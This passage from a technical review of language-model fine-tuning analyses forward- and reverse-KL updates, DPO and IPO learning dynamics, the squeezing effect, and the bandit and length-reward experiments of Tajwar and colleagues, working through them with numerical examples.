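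In Case 2, two responses have the same target probability and both are currently below it, with $x_1$ the likelier of the two. Suppose the target probability is 0.45 for each, and their current probabilities under the policy are 0.10 and 0.01. Forward KL raises the rarer response's logit more, by 0.44 compared with 0.35, because that response is further below its target. Reverse KL raises the likelier response's logit by 0.33 and the rarer one's by only 0.06, so the rarer response falls further behind an equally good one. The published proof is an attempt to show that $\Delta^r$ is positive, which requires a large enough gap between the two current probabilities. The theorem states a weaker inequality, $\Delta^r>\Delta^f$, which holds whenever both responses are below their target.

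In Case 3, the policy overproduces two responses, again with equal targets. Reverse KL now lowers the likelier one, relative to the other, more than forward KL does. The proof requires the target to be small compared with $p(x_2)$, and a target below $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}p(x_2)$ is small enough. For example, if the current probabilities are 0.50 and 0.30, both targets are 0.01, and a third response has the remaining probability, then $\Delta^r$ is −0.40 and $\Delta^f$ is −0.20.

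Case 3 comes closest to helping a misaligned peak, since the update takes probability away from responses that the target disfavours. But it compares these responses only with each other, so it doesn't show whether the peak gains the probability they lose. It also doesn't cover a policy with one dominant response. In the running example, A's logit falls by 0.25 under reverse KL and by 0.85 under forward KL. The fall is smaller under reverse KL because A has so much of the probability that its own log-ratio makes up nearly all of the KL, and the two terms in the bracket almost cancel.

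Theorem 6.5 therefore describes fast movement among responses that the policy already produces. This fits an aligned peak better than a misaligned one, so the theorem does not support the claim about misaligned peaks. The experimental claim could still be right, but it would need a different explanation.

### Slow starts in reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient methods have the same factor of $p_j$. When the objective is expected reward with no penalty, the gradient for each logit is $p_j\,(r_j-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses how this affects training with exact gradients, without sampling noise.

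They proved that the policy's shortfall from the best reward after $t$ steps is at most $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training. Since $c$ cannot exceed the starting probability, a starting probability of 1% makes $1/c^2$ at least 10,000, and one in a million makes it at least $10^{12}$. This is an upper bound, so training may go faster. But a related example shows that the gradient can be tiny far from the optimum. With rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and a small probability $2\varepsilon$ on the best response, the policy falls more than half a point short of the optimum while the gradient's length is at most $3\varepsilon$.

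A numerical example from Mei and colleagues is closer to a misaligned peak. Three responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with 94% probability on the worst. If the best response starts with 5% and the second-best with 1%, the policy is close to optimal after about 100 steps. If those two percentages are swapped, the policy takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best response. In the slow run, the first update raises the second-best response's logit by more than four times as much as the best response's, because the second-best is five times as likely and its reward is almost as high.

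The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a hardness result by Li and colleagues that establishes the same point for problems with many steps. It also describes a remedy by Agarwal and colleagues, which penalises the policy for letting any probability get too close to zero. Mei and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus, which rewards spread-out probabilities, makes convergence exponentially fast, but to a softened optimum.

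*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* puts the factor at the centre of its account of collapse. For two outcomes $i$ and $j$, with $a_i$ for the amount by which outcome $i$'s reward exceeds the average, its Theorem 3.1 gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one grows faster, which increases its lead and makes it grow faster still. The paper's conclusion that the process has a point of no return, and that the starting values of $p_i a_i$ determine the winner, is too strong when one response is strictly best. Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients converges to the best response from any starting point, and the slow run above illustrates this. The paper's conclusion is more realistic when training has a limited number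 of steps, or when the best response stops appearing in the samples.

The paper's remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its current probability. The logits then change at the rate

$$r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k=\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big)\left(\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}-p_i\right),$$

which is the forward-KL update with a target proportional to reward. So the cure for collapse in reinforcement learning turns out to be a mode-covering step. On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version found all four and cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003.

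For a rare peak, the correction still depends on sampling, because the algorithm estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency within a group of samples. A group of eight would contain C about 8% of the time. When it did, C would usually appear once, so its estimated probability would be 1/8 and the correction would multiply its reward by 8. With C's true probability of 1%, the factor would be 100.

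### A reverse-KL step that lowers reward

A step towards a better policy can even make the current one worse. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, show this for distillation, in which a student policy learns to match a teacher. Their example has three responses:

| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
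| Student | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The teacher's expected reward is 0.325 and the student's is 0.275. The largest mismatch is on the mediocre response, which the student produces nine times as often as the teacher. A reverse-KL step therefore takes probability mainly from the mediocre response, and about four fifths of that probability goes to the bad one. The student's expected reward falls at a rate of 0.194 per unit of learning rate.

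Agrawal and colleagues use a natural-gradient step, which corrects for the shape of the softmax and so removes the factor $p_j$ from the logit update. A plain logit step also lowers reward in this example, at a rate of 0.131. They prove that forward cross-entropy, which has the same gradient as forward KL for a fixed teacher, avoids the problem under natural-gradient steps. The student's probabilities then move straight towards the teacher's, so reward rises whenever the teacher is better. This guarantee depends on the kind of step as well as the divergence, since the plain forward-KL step from Lemma 6.4 lowers reward in this example at a rate of 0.052.

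The example does not carry over directly to preference training. Its teacher gives most of its probability to a worthless response, whereas the penalised optimum reweights the reference policy towards higher-reward responses. If training starts at the reference policy and targets the optimum for the correct rewards, the first small reverse-KL step raises expected reward unless all the rewards are equal.

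In experiments with Qwen3-8B on science questions, the forward-KL method generally did better than an existing reverse-KL method, whose best-of-16 score in biology fell markedly after about 100 steps. The two methods also assign credit to early tokens differently, so the choice of KL divergence may not be the only cause.

### One contrastive step

DPO and IPO do not minimise the reverse KL, so their updates need a separate calculation. This one starts again from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and takes one step of size 1 on a pair in which C is preferred.

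| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Raise C | 0.770 | 0.173 | 0.057 |
| Raise C and reject A | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 |
| Raise C and reject B | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| Reject B only | 0.980 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

The likelihood update alone multiplies C's probability by almost six. Also rejecting A adds very little. Rejecting B halves the result and makes A more dominant than before.

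Likelihood training on one response already lowers the logits of the others. The gradient of $\log\pi(C)$ raises C's logit by 0.99 and lowers A's by 0.90 and B's by 0.09. A contrastive loss also subtracts the gradient for the rejected response, which leaves +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for everything else. If the rejected response is A, its logit falls by 1 instead of 0.90. If the rejected response is B, A's logit does not change.

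Lemma 6.2 in Tajwar and colleagues has to be read with this in mind. It covers updates of the form

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\big[c_1\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-c_2\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big],$$

where $c_2=0$ gives likelihood training. The lemma promises that for any model there is some suitable dataset on which a positive $c_2$ widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses at least as much as $c_2=0$ does. The proof fixes a preferred response and averages over rejected responses drawn from the policy. The average of $\nabla\log\pi(y_l)$ is zero, so the interference between the two gradients averages out, while the direct effect of pushing down does not. At least one rejected response must therefore work. The proof does not show that the rejected responses in an actual dataset will.

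To show that the preferred response itself gains, the lemma adds a condition, which is that the two gradients must on average point in unrelated or opposing directions:

$$\nabla\log\pi(y_w)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\le 0.$$

With independent logits this becomes

$$\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)\ \ge\ \sum_y\pi(y)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent samples from the policy are the same response, which is 0.82 here. Rejecting A meets the condition because 0.01 + 0.90 = 0.91, but rejecting B doesn't because the sum is only 0.10. A negative gradient helps a rare preferred response when the policy often produces the rejected response.

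On average, DPO has no advantage over Pref-FT on the first step, even though most rejected responses in a dataset drawn from the reference policy are of this kind. At the start, DPO weights every pair equally. Because both responses in a pair come from the reference policy, the gradients for winners and losers sum to zero on average. Pushing down the losers therefore has the same average effect as raising the winners, and DPO's first expected update is β times that of Pref-FT, for any model and any rewards.

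The two methods diverge later, as each approaches its own end point. DPO's preference pairs stay fixed as the policy changes, so a growing share of its updates acts on responses the policy has stopped producing.

### The squeezing effect

Pushing down a response that is already unlikely mostly raises the probability of the most likely response, while nearly every other response loses probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. In the last row of the table, rejecting B frees about 0.07 of probability, but A gains 0.08 because C loses more than half of its probability.

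The softmax causes this. Lowering $\log\pi(B)$ raises every other response's logit in proportion to its current probability, so A's logit rises by 0.90 and C's by 0.01. After normalisation, a response gains probability only if its logit rose by more than the average. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization (2026)* proves a version of this result for classification, in which the most probable wrong class gains probability and the correct class loses it.

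*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses this effect to explain why running DPO for too long makes even the desired responses less likely. In the table, C still becomes more likely when B is the rejected response, because the same step also raises C's probability directly. But DPO trains on many pairs, and a step that makes a rejected response less likely can do the same to preferred responses from other pairs.

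The size of the push depends on whether the loss lowers the probability of a response or the logarithm of that probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses a loss that lowers the probability of an error. The boost to another token $k$ is proportional to $\pi(\text{error})\,\pi(k)$, which shrinks as the error becomes rare. DPO lowers the logarithm, which removes the factor $\pi(\text{error})$. A rejected response with a probability of one in a billion therefore still raises A's logit as much as B does. On-policy sampling restores the factor, because the policy seldom samples its rare errors and so training seldom pushes them down. This is one reason to expect on-policy DPO to be safer than offline DPO.

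DPO has a partial safeguard, since the weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns to rank it correctly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this weight shrinks too slowly. When the modelled chance that the preferred response wins is between 80% and 99%, the rejected response may already be very unlikely, but the remaining update can still do damage.

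Squeezing is the same shift of probability that led Tajwar and colleagues to call contrastive losses mode-seeking. It helps when the reference policy's most likely responses have high reward. When they have low reward, squeezing strengthens the behavior that training is supposed to remove, contrary to the headline claim, unless the rejected response is an example of that behavior.

Shared parameters complicate this analysis because an update on one response also changes the probability of others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, tracked how supervised training on preferred responses affected other responses in models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Rephrasings of the preferred responses, which the models never trained on, became more likely at first and less likely later. Ungrammatical text became less likely from the start. So training on similar responses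 can make a rare response more likely, and rejecting a response can also make similar ones less likely.

### Damping the push

If the harm comes from rejecting responses that are already unlikely, an obvious remedy is to stop pushing once they are unlikely enough. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, do this with a gate that multiplies the rejected term in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r^+-g\,r^-]\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,[\,s-0.10\,]\big).$$

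Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the log-ratios of policy to reference for the preferred and rejected responses, and $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate is almost fully open when $s$ is 0.20, half open at 0.10, and less than 1% open near zero. A second version uses the least likely tokens instead of the average, and is always at least 44% open.

The gate does roughly what the one-step calculation suggests it should. If each response in the example is a single token, the gate for B is 0.38. A step that prefers C and rejects B then takes C to 0.045, compared with 0.028 without the gate, and A falls to 0.858 instead of rising. If the step rejects A, the gate stays open and has no effect. So when the rejected response is rare, the gate moves DPO back towards ordinary likelihood training, which takes C to 0.057.

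Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M, a small open language model, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table shows changes in log-probability relative to the supervised starting model. Cal-DPO is an earlier variant that keeps the implicit reward close to a fixed target.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
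| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Ordinary DPO produced the widest gap between preferred and rejected responses, but it made the preferred responses about 150,000 times less likely. Over the same run, the log-probability of the model's most confident output rose by 5.85, as expected from the squeezing effect. Gating reversed the fall in the preferred responses' probability but produced a smaller gap. IPO reached the same gap as gated DPO and avoided most of the fall without a gate, which suggests that much of gating's benefit comes from limiting the gap. The gate's clearer advantage over IPO is that it spares unrelated responses.

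The gated versions also did better in the paper's pairwise evaluations, which matters because raising the likelihood of a dataset's preferred responses does not necessarily improve output. Zhang and colleagues had earlier used a similar weight to train Qwen2.5-VL, a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model. Their method scored 74.6 on MMMU, a test of questions about images, compared with 71.1 for DPO and 70.2 for the starting model. It also changed the supervised stage before DPO, but in their ablations most of the gain came from the weighting.

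*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* finds that sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a slightly shifted point, counteracts squeezing when the shift is in the right direction for the rejected term. With GPT-2 on a dataset of answer comparisons, this change made preferred responses more likely and stopped the probability of the most confident response from growing.

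Similar concerns apply to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where wrong answers supply the negative gradient. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and measured how often at least one of 128 attempts at a problem was correct. On the 2025 AIME, this score did not rise steadily with more training, whether the training set had 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions. They attribute the stall to squeezing, but the measurements fit any process that concentrates the policy.

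Their remedy alternates GRPO with forward-KL training on the model's own earlier answers, favouring those to which it assigns low probability. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the 128-attempt score on BRUMO, another mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of thirty. The forward-KL training can include incorrect answers, so its main effect is to spread probability out again. Like dividing rewards by probability, it adds a mode-covering step to a mode-seeking method.

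Squeezing, like the end points, is a problem for the advice to add a negative gradient when the data are skewed away from the reference policy. In such data, the policy may hardly ever produce either response in a pair. If the rejected response has almost no probability, one contrastive step takes C from 0.01 to 0.027, less than half of what likelihood training achieves. A contrastive loss could still do better if rejecting one response also weakened a trait it shares with A. Rejecting an overlong answer, for example, may teach the model to write less in general, even if it would never have written that answer. Independent logits leave out this generalisation, so only experiments with real networks can show how much it matters.

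## Bandit experiments with a known reward

Experiments with a small transformer can include generalisation, which models with independent logits leave out. Tajwar and colleagues trained one on a bandit problem, in which the policy gives one response to a prompt and receives one reward. This let them control the true reward exactly, though there were still far too many possible responses for the policy to try them all.

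### Tokens, rewards and the reference policy

The vocabulary has 100 tokens, numbered 0 to 99. A prompt is a single token and a response is ten tokens. Each token in the response earns a reward according to one of two formulas, and the reward for the whole response is the average over its ten tokens:

$$R_1(a)=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-70}{10}\right)^2\right],\qquad R_2(a)=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-20}{10}\right)^2\right].$$

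A token at the peak earns 1, one ten places away earns 0.37, and one twenty places away earns 0.02. Neither formula includes the prompt, so the best response is the same for every prompt.

To build the reference policy, Tajwar and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, with location −0.7 and scale 0.4. They clipped the numbers to the interval from −1 to 1, divided the interval into 100 equal bins, and used the share of numbers in each bin as the probability of one token. They then trained a transformer with 0.9 million parameters to match these probabilities and started every later run from this model. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and used the best of ten learning rates.

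The clipping has a large effect because about 37% of this Cauchy distribution lies outside the interval. In most numerical software, clipping moves an outlying number to the nearest end of the interval, which would give token 0 about 31% of the probability and token 99 about 7%. If the outlying numbers were discarded instead, the published formula, which divides by all 10,000, would give probabilities that do not sum to one.

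Token 0 is by far the most likely token under the reference policy, and its reward is close to zero under both reward functions. Tajwar and colleagues describe the peak of $R_2$ as roughly aligned with the mode of the reference policy. This is true of the policy's hump around tokens 14 and 15, which have a probability of 1.6% each, but not of its spike at token 0.

### How far apart the two cases are

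The Cauchy formula gives the following values, apart from sampling noise in the 10,000 draws. Token 70, for example, should appear about 18 times, give or take 4.

| | $R_1$, peak at token 70 | $R_2$, peak at token 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of the peak token | 0.0018 | 0.015 |
| Share of tokens within ten places of the peak | 4% | 29% |
| Chance that ten single-token draws include one of these | 33% | 97% |
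| Probability of a perfect ten-token response | $4\times10^{-28}$ | $5\times10^{-19}$ |
| KL divergence of a policy that always gives the perfect response | 63 | 42 |
| Average reward of the reference policy | 0.03 | 0.25 |

For single tokens, the contrast between a misaligned and an aligned peak is clear. Ten draws will usually miss the neighbourhood of token 70 and almost always hit the neighbourhood of token 20. (If the outlying numbers were discarded after all and the rest rescaled, the shares within ten places would be 6% and 46%.)

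The reference policy almost never produces the perfect whole response under either $R_1$ or $R_2$. There are $10^{20}$ possible responses, so a policy that picked tokens uniformly at random would produce any given one with probability $10^{-20}$. The reference policy produces the perfect $R_2$ response only about 50 times as often, so no realistic dataset would contain it. The peak of $R_2$ is therefore also misaligned with what the reference policy often produces, though much less so than the peak of $R_1$.

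Learning is possible in both cases because averaging over tokens gives partial credit. A response with one token at the peak and nine worthless ones earns 0.1, and a second token at the peak raises that to 0.2. A method can learn which tokens are good without seeing a good response. Many language tasks don't give partial credit. For example, a mathematical proof with one correct line in ten usually earns nothing.

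$R_2$ also leaves somewhat less room for improvement than $R_1$. The reference policy starts 0.75 below the maximum under $R_2$ and 0.97 below it under $R_1$. By contrast, the aligned case in the earlier three-response example started only 0.10 below the maximum.

### Offline training

In the offline experiment, Tajwar and colleagues collected responses from the reference policy once and compared four ways of learning from these responses: best-of-N, reward-weighted regression (RWR), IPO, and best-of-N with an added term that lowers the probability of the responses it did not select. The first two have no negative gradient.

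IPO did better than best-of-N and RWR under both rewards. Under $R_1$ it also reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. Under $R_2$ its lead over RWR, the best method without a negative gradient, was smaller. Best-of-N got a higher reward under $R_2$ than under $R_1$.

Adding the push-down term to best-of-N improved it significantly under both rewards, which is the cleanest evidence in the bandit experiments that a negative gradient helps. Tajwar and colleagues first write that the term closes the gap to IPO, but later that this version still underperforms, so the term probably only narrows the gap.

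The comparison between IPO and plain best-of-N is less controlled, because IPO gets more information from the same responses. Best-of-N trains on only the best of the ten responses to each prompt, while IPO trains on every pair with different rewards, up to 45 per prompt, so it also learns how the other nine responses rank.

### Where IPO's lead comes from

IPO's lead is surprisingly large. Tajwar and colleagues report an average reward of 0.82 for offline IPO under $R_1$, although the data came from a policy with an average reward of 0.03. If training adjusts each response separately, neither best-of-N nor IPO should come close to that score.

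Best-of-N is limited by the average reward of the responses it selects, because a model that reproduces them perfectly has that same average. The best of ten reference samples has an average reward of about 0.12 under $R_1$ and 0.42 under $R_2$.

IPO's limit takes one more step. Tajwar and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.05 and labelled pairs without noise, so IPO's target gap is $1/(2\tau)=10$. Let $q(y)$ be the share of comparisons that response $y$ wins against random reference samples. In a share $q$ of its pairs, the loss asks for the log-ratio of $y$ to be 10 higher than its opponent's, and in the rest for it to be 10 lower. The best compromise puts $y$ at $10q-10(1-q)=20q-10$ above the average, which gives

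$$\pi_{\text{IPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{20\,q(y)}.$$

Reference samples have values of $q$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so after normalising, no response can become more than about 20 times as likely as under the reference policy, only twice the limit for best-of-10. The policy that exactly optimises the loss has an average reward of about 0.15 under $R_1$, far below that of the trained model.

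The likely explanation is that the transformer learned about tokens instead of whole responses. Suppose it can only give each token a score $s$ and add the scores up:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}s(y_i)+\text{constant}.$$

Under $R_1$, a response with token 70 in one position and the other nine drawn at random beats a random response about 94% of the time, compared with about 47% for token 0 in that position. The best-fitting scores therefore differ by about $20\times0.47$, or a little over 9, which makes token 70 about 10,000 times as likely relative to token 0 as it was before. The reference policy produces token 0 about 170 times as often as token 70, so token 70 becomes much more likely than token 0. The new scores apply at all ten positions, so the model can produce ten good tokens in a row even though the data almost never contain more than three.

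The table compares these calculations, which assume unlimited pairs and full convergence.

| Average reward | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Best-of-10, reproduced exactly | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| IPO, each response adjusted separately | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| IPO, one score per token | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last row is close to the reported 0.82. It also fits the offline results, since IPO's lead over best-of-10 would be nearly 0.8 under $R_1$ and less than 0.5 under $R_2$. IPO reaches about the same level under both, and its lead shrinks under $R_2$ because the likelihood-only method starts from better samples.

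Best-of-N gains nothing from sharing scores across positions. A model with independent tokens, trained by likelihood on the selected responses, learns how often each token appears in them. Because the reward is an average over tokens, the model's average reward is 0.12, the same as that of the selected responses. IPO instead learns which features separate winners from losers, so it can produce responses with more of these features than any winner had.

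RWR has the same limitation, but its weights rise much more steeply with reward. Tajwar and colleagues divide the normalised reward by 0.1 and exponentiate it, so a response one standard deviation better than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. In effect, the model copies the best few responses in each batch. Even the best of 1,000 reference responses would typically have a reward of only about 0.28 under $R_1$, but about 0.64 under $R_2$. This may be why RWR was the strongest likelihood-only method under $R_2$.

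The push-down term in best-of-N probably works similarly to IPO. Each rejected response is rare as a whole, but about 97% of reference responses contain at least one token 0, so pushing down the nine rejected responses mostly pushes down tokens that the policy produces often. This is the favourable case in the one-step calculation.

This is good evidence that a negative gradient can help when high-reward responses are rare. The advantage comes from a network that generalizes across responses and a reward that is summed over tokens, not from the mechanism in Theorem 6.5.

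### The one-token version

Tajwar and colleagues also tried a simpler bandit where each response is a single token. In this setting, best-of-N did better than IPO under $R_2$. They suggest that the response space is small enough for maximum likelihood to work well.

With one token per response, the best of ten reference samples earns about 0.87 on average under $R_2$, but only 0.28 under $R_1$. Under $R_2$, Best-of-N can therefore come close to the maximum by copying sampled responses, and there are no combinations of tokens for IPO to find.

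The one-token $R_2$ case is the only reported bandit in which the reference policy regularly produces near-perfect responses, and the only one in which the negative gradient lost. This supports the claim about aligned peaks better than the main experiment does. But IPO's exact optimum in this case would earn about 0.96, so IPO should have won with unlimited data and training. It must have lost because of the finite data, the optimisation or the limited training time, and the published description is too brief to tell which.

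### Fresh samples

Tajwar and colleagues tested how fresh the samples need to be in on-policy training by running best-of-N with the same total amount of data, collected in batches of different sizes. With large batches, the policy trains for longer on responses from an older version of itself.

Small, frequent batches gave faster learning and better results under both rewards. Large batches slowed learning badly under $R_1$ but were much less harmful under $R_2$. Large batches also let the policy move further from the version that produced its data, as measured by KL divergence.

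A rough calculation suggests why $R_1$ is more sensitive. If each round of best-of-10 copied its selected responses exactly, no response could become more than ten times as likely per round. For $R_1$, going from $4\times10^{-28}$ to near certainty would take at least 28 rounds, compared with 19 for the perfect $R_2$ response. A transformer that generalises can be faster, but with a fixed budget, larger batches always mean fewer rounds, and $R_1$ needs more rounds because its best response starts out less likely.

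With on-policy RWR, reusing each batch for more gradient steps generally slowed convergence, but convergence was faster with five steps than with two, and with ten than with seven. There is no obvious reason for this pattern, and with five seeds it may be partly noise.

The final rewards under $R_1$ allow a comparison of fresh samples with a negative gradient. The numbers in brackets are probably standard errors, but the paper does not label them.

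| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Reward under $R_1$ | Hours to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO | no | yes | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.7 |
| On-policy RWR | yes | no | 0.88 (0.01) | 0.12 |
| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 0.93 |
| On-policy IPO | yes | yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 0.12 |

On-policy RWR has no negative gradient, yet it scored slightly higher than offline IPO and converged about fourteen times as fast. Either on-policy sampling or a negative gradient was enough to get most of the way to a distant peak, which supports the "or" version of the paper's claim. With on-policy samples, adding a negative gradient raised the reward by only 0.04. Tajwar and colleagues also found that on-policy IPO learned faster and ended with a higher reward than offline IPO under $R_2$, but they give no matching table of final rewards, so it is unclear how much the 0.04 would shrink with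 an easier peak.

The comparison favours the on-policy methods in one respect, because they receive the true reward for each new response they sample, while offline IPO uses only the original preference data. In ordinary preference training, on-policy methods have only a reward model trained on that same data.

### Preferred responses that become less likely

Tajwar and colleagues also followed the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses during offline contrastive training, with datasets of different sizes. With few prompts, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely, as one would hope. With many prompts, preferred responses became less likely too, even though the loss tries to raise them. (The text says that the method was IPO, while the figure's caption says DPO.)

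They attribute this to model capacity, since a small model can treat each response separately only if there are not too many of them.

The one-score-per-token calculation gives the same result and shows that it need not be a sign of failure. Preferred responses become less likely because the policy shifts probability to much better ones. Under $R_1$, the fitted policy picks a token near 70 at almost every position. The average preferred response in the dataset has perhaps one such token and nine others, so the fitted policy almost never produces it. Its log-probability falls by about 40, and the rejected response's falls by about 5 more than that.

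The squeezing effect could also make preferred responses less likely, but here it would move the probability to token 0, which is worthless. A policy with an average reward of 0.82 can put at most 18% of its probability on worthless tokens, so in the offline IPO run under $R_1$ most of the probability must have gone to better ones. A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. The fall is harmful only if the responses that replace them are bad, and checking that requires sampling from the policy and scoring the samples.

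### Limits of the design

The bandit experiments test only two positions of the peak. The claim that a negative gradient matters more as the peak gets further from the reference policy describes a trend, and two positions cannot show its shape or where it levels off. More positions would be easy to test with the same code. Moving the peak to tokens 30, 40, 50 and 60 would put about 21%, 13%, 8% and 6% of the reference policy's tokens within ten places of it, filling the gap between the current 29% and 4%.

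*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses a graded design to study the related question of whether a model learns rewards better from individual scores or from differences between responses to the same prompt. In its synthetic bandits, the actions are the corners of a cube. One parameter, from 0 to 0.5, controls how often the data compare actions on opposite faces, and another controls the size of an irrelevant part of the reward. The experiment can therefore separately vary two factors that may determine which loss does better. In the token bandit, by contrast, moving the peak changes several things at once, including the starting reward, the KL divergence needed to reach the peak, and the number of useful tokens in the data.

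Both rewards also have a single smooth peak, so any token that earns a noticeable reward is already close to it. They contain no trap like the second-best response in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. The experiments therefore don't test one of the main reasons mode-seeking training might fail on a misaligned peak.

The labels are also unrealistically good. Under $R_1$, the average rewards of two random reference responses differ by about 0.05. If a judge followed the Bradley-Terry model with rewards on this scale, the better response would win only about 51% of the time. In the experiment it always wins, however small the difference. In roughly a fifth of the pairs, neither response has any token within 18 places of the peak, yet IPO still targets the full gap of 10. Offline IPO depends heavily on the signal that separates good tokens from bad ones, and noisy labels would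 weaken it. Noise would also hurt best-of-N, which depends on identifying the best of ten responses.

The last omission is reward-model error, which Tajwar and colleagues deliberately left out of the token bandit. On-policy training there has no reward errors to exploit, and there is no downside to moving as far from the reference policy as the reward allows. In another set of synthetic bandits, *Policy Optimization in RLHF* compares DPO with methods that learn a reward model from preferences and then train the policy on new responses scored by that model. The version that also used new prompts without preference labels did better than both DPO and the version limited to the original prompts. So fresh samples can help even when a learned model has to score them, at least in a setting simple enough for that model to generalise well.

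## Language-model experiments with length as the reward

The length experiments again use a learned reward model. A policy can raise such a model's score by exploiting its errors, so Tajwar and colleagues chose a true reward they could compute, one that depends only on the length of a response. They labelled preference pairs with this reward, trained a reward model on the pairs, and gave the on-policy methods only that model's scores. They could still track the true reward by measuring the length of the responses.

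### Three settings

In Min Length, the shorter response in each pair wins, so the best possible response is empty. In Mode Length, the response whose length is closer to 203 wins. Skew Length uses the same reward as Min Length but changes the data. Tajwar and colleagues cut each response from the supervised model, with 95% probability, to a length drawn from an exponential distribution, and otherwise leave it unchanged. Most of the resulting responses are short.

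| | Data close to what the reference policy produces | Data far from it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned peak | Mode Length | not tested |
| Misaligned peak | Min Length | Skew Length |

The empty cell matters because the advice for aligned peaks doesn't account for the data. Suppose the target length is 203 and most responses in the dataset have been cut short, so the longer response in a pair usually wins. Pref-FT and DPO could then both do worse than no training. Pref-FT would train the model on responses that are still far too short, moving it away from a peak it was already on. DPO would train it to prefer longer responses and might overshoot the target.

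The policy was Pythia-1.4B, and the reward model was Pythia-410M. Responses could have at most 256 tokens. For DPO, Tajwar and colleagues list five learning rates, from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$, and four values of β, from 0.01 to 0.5. For Pref-FT, they list only four learning rates, the highest of which is half of DPO's highest. If they tried every combination, they tuned DPO over twenty settings and Pref-FT over only four. PPO started with a KL coefficient of 0.2, which changed during training, so its penalty also differed from DPO's.

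### Offline results

The results match what the claim about peaks predicts. DPO produced much shorter responses than Pref-FT and offline RWR in Min Length and Skew Length, while all three methods performed about equally in Mode Length.

Much of the gap in Min Length follows from the data, though. Let $S(t)$ be the share of responses longer than $t$. The area under $S$ is the average length, and the shorter of two independent responses is longer than $t$ with probability $S(t)^2$. If 203 is the average in tokens and the 256-token cap also applied to the dataset, the average preferred response has a length of

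$$\int_0^{256}S(t)^2\,dt\;\ge\;\frac{1}{256}\left(\int_0^{256}S(t)\,dt\right)^2=\frac{203^2}{256}\approx 161.$$

So whatever the learning rate, even a model that reproduced the preferred responses perfectly would write responses only about a fifth shorter than the reference policy's.

Skew Length is a fairer test because the preferred responses are already short, so Pref-FT could get most of the possible gain in reward by copying them. DPO still did better than Pref-FT, but it is hard to say by how much because Tajwar and colleagues show this comparison only as training curves.

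### Final lengths

The paper does report final lengths for four other combinations of method and sampling. The numbers in brackets measure spread, but the paper does not specify which kind.

| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | no | yes | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| On-policy RWR | yes | no | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| PPO | yes | yes | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
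| On-policy DPO | yes | yes | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

In Min Length, training with a negative gradient and no fresh samples reduced the length to 1, while training with fresh samples alone reduced it only to 65.5. In the token bandit, however, on-policy RWR did slightly better than offline IPO. PPO's spread in Min Length is larger than its average, and lengths cannot be negative, so some of its runs or responses must have been close to zero and others much longer.

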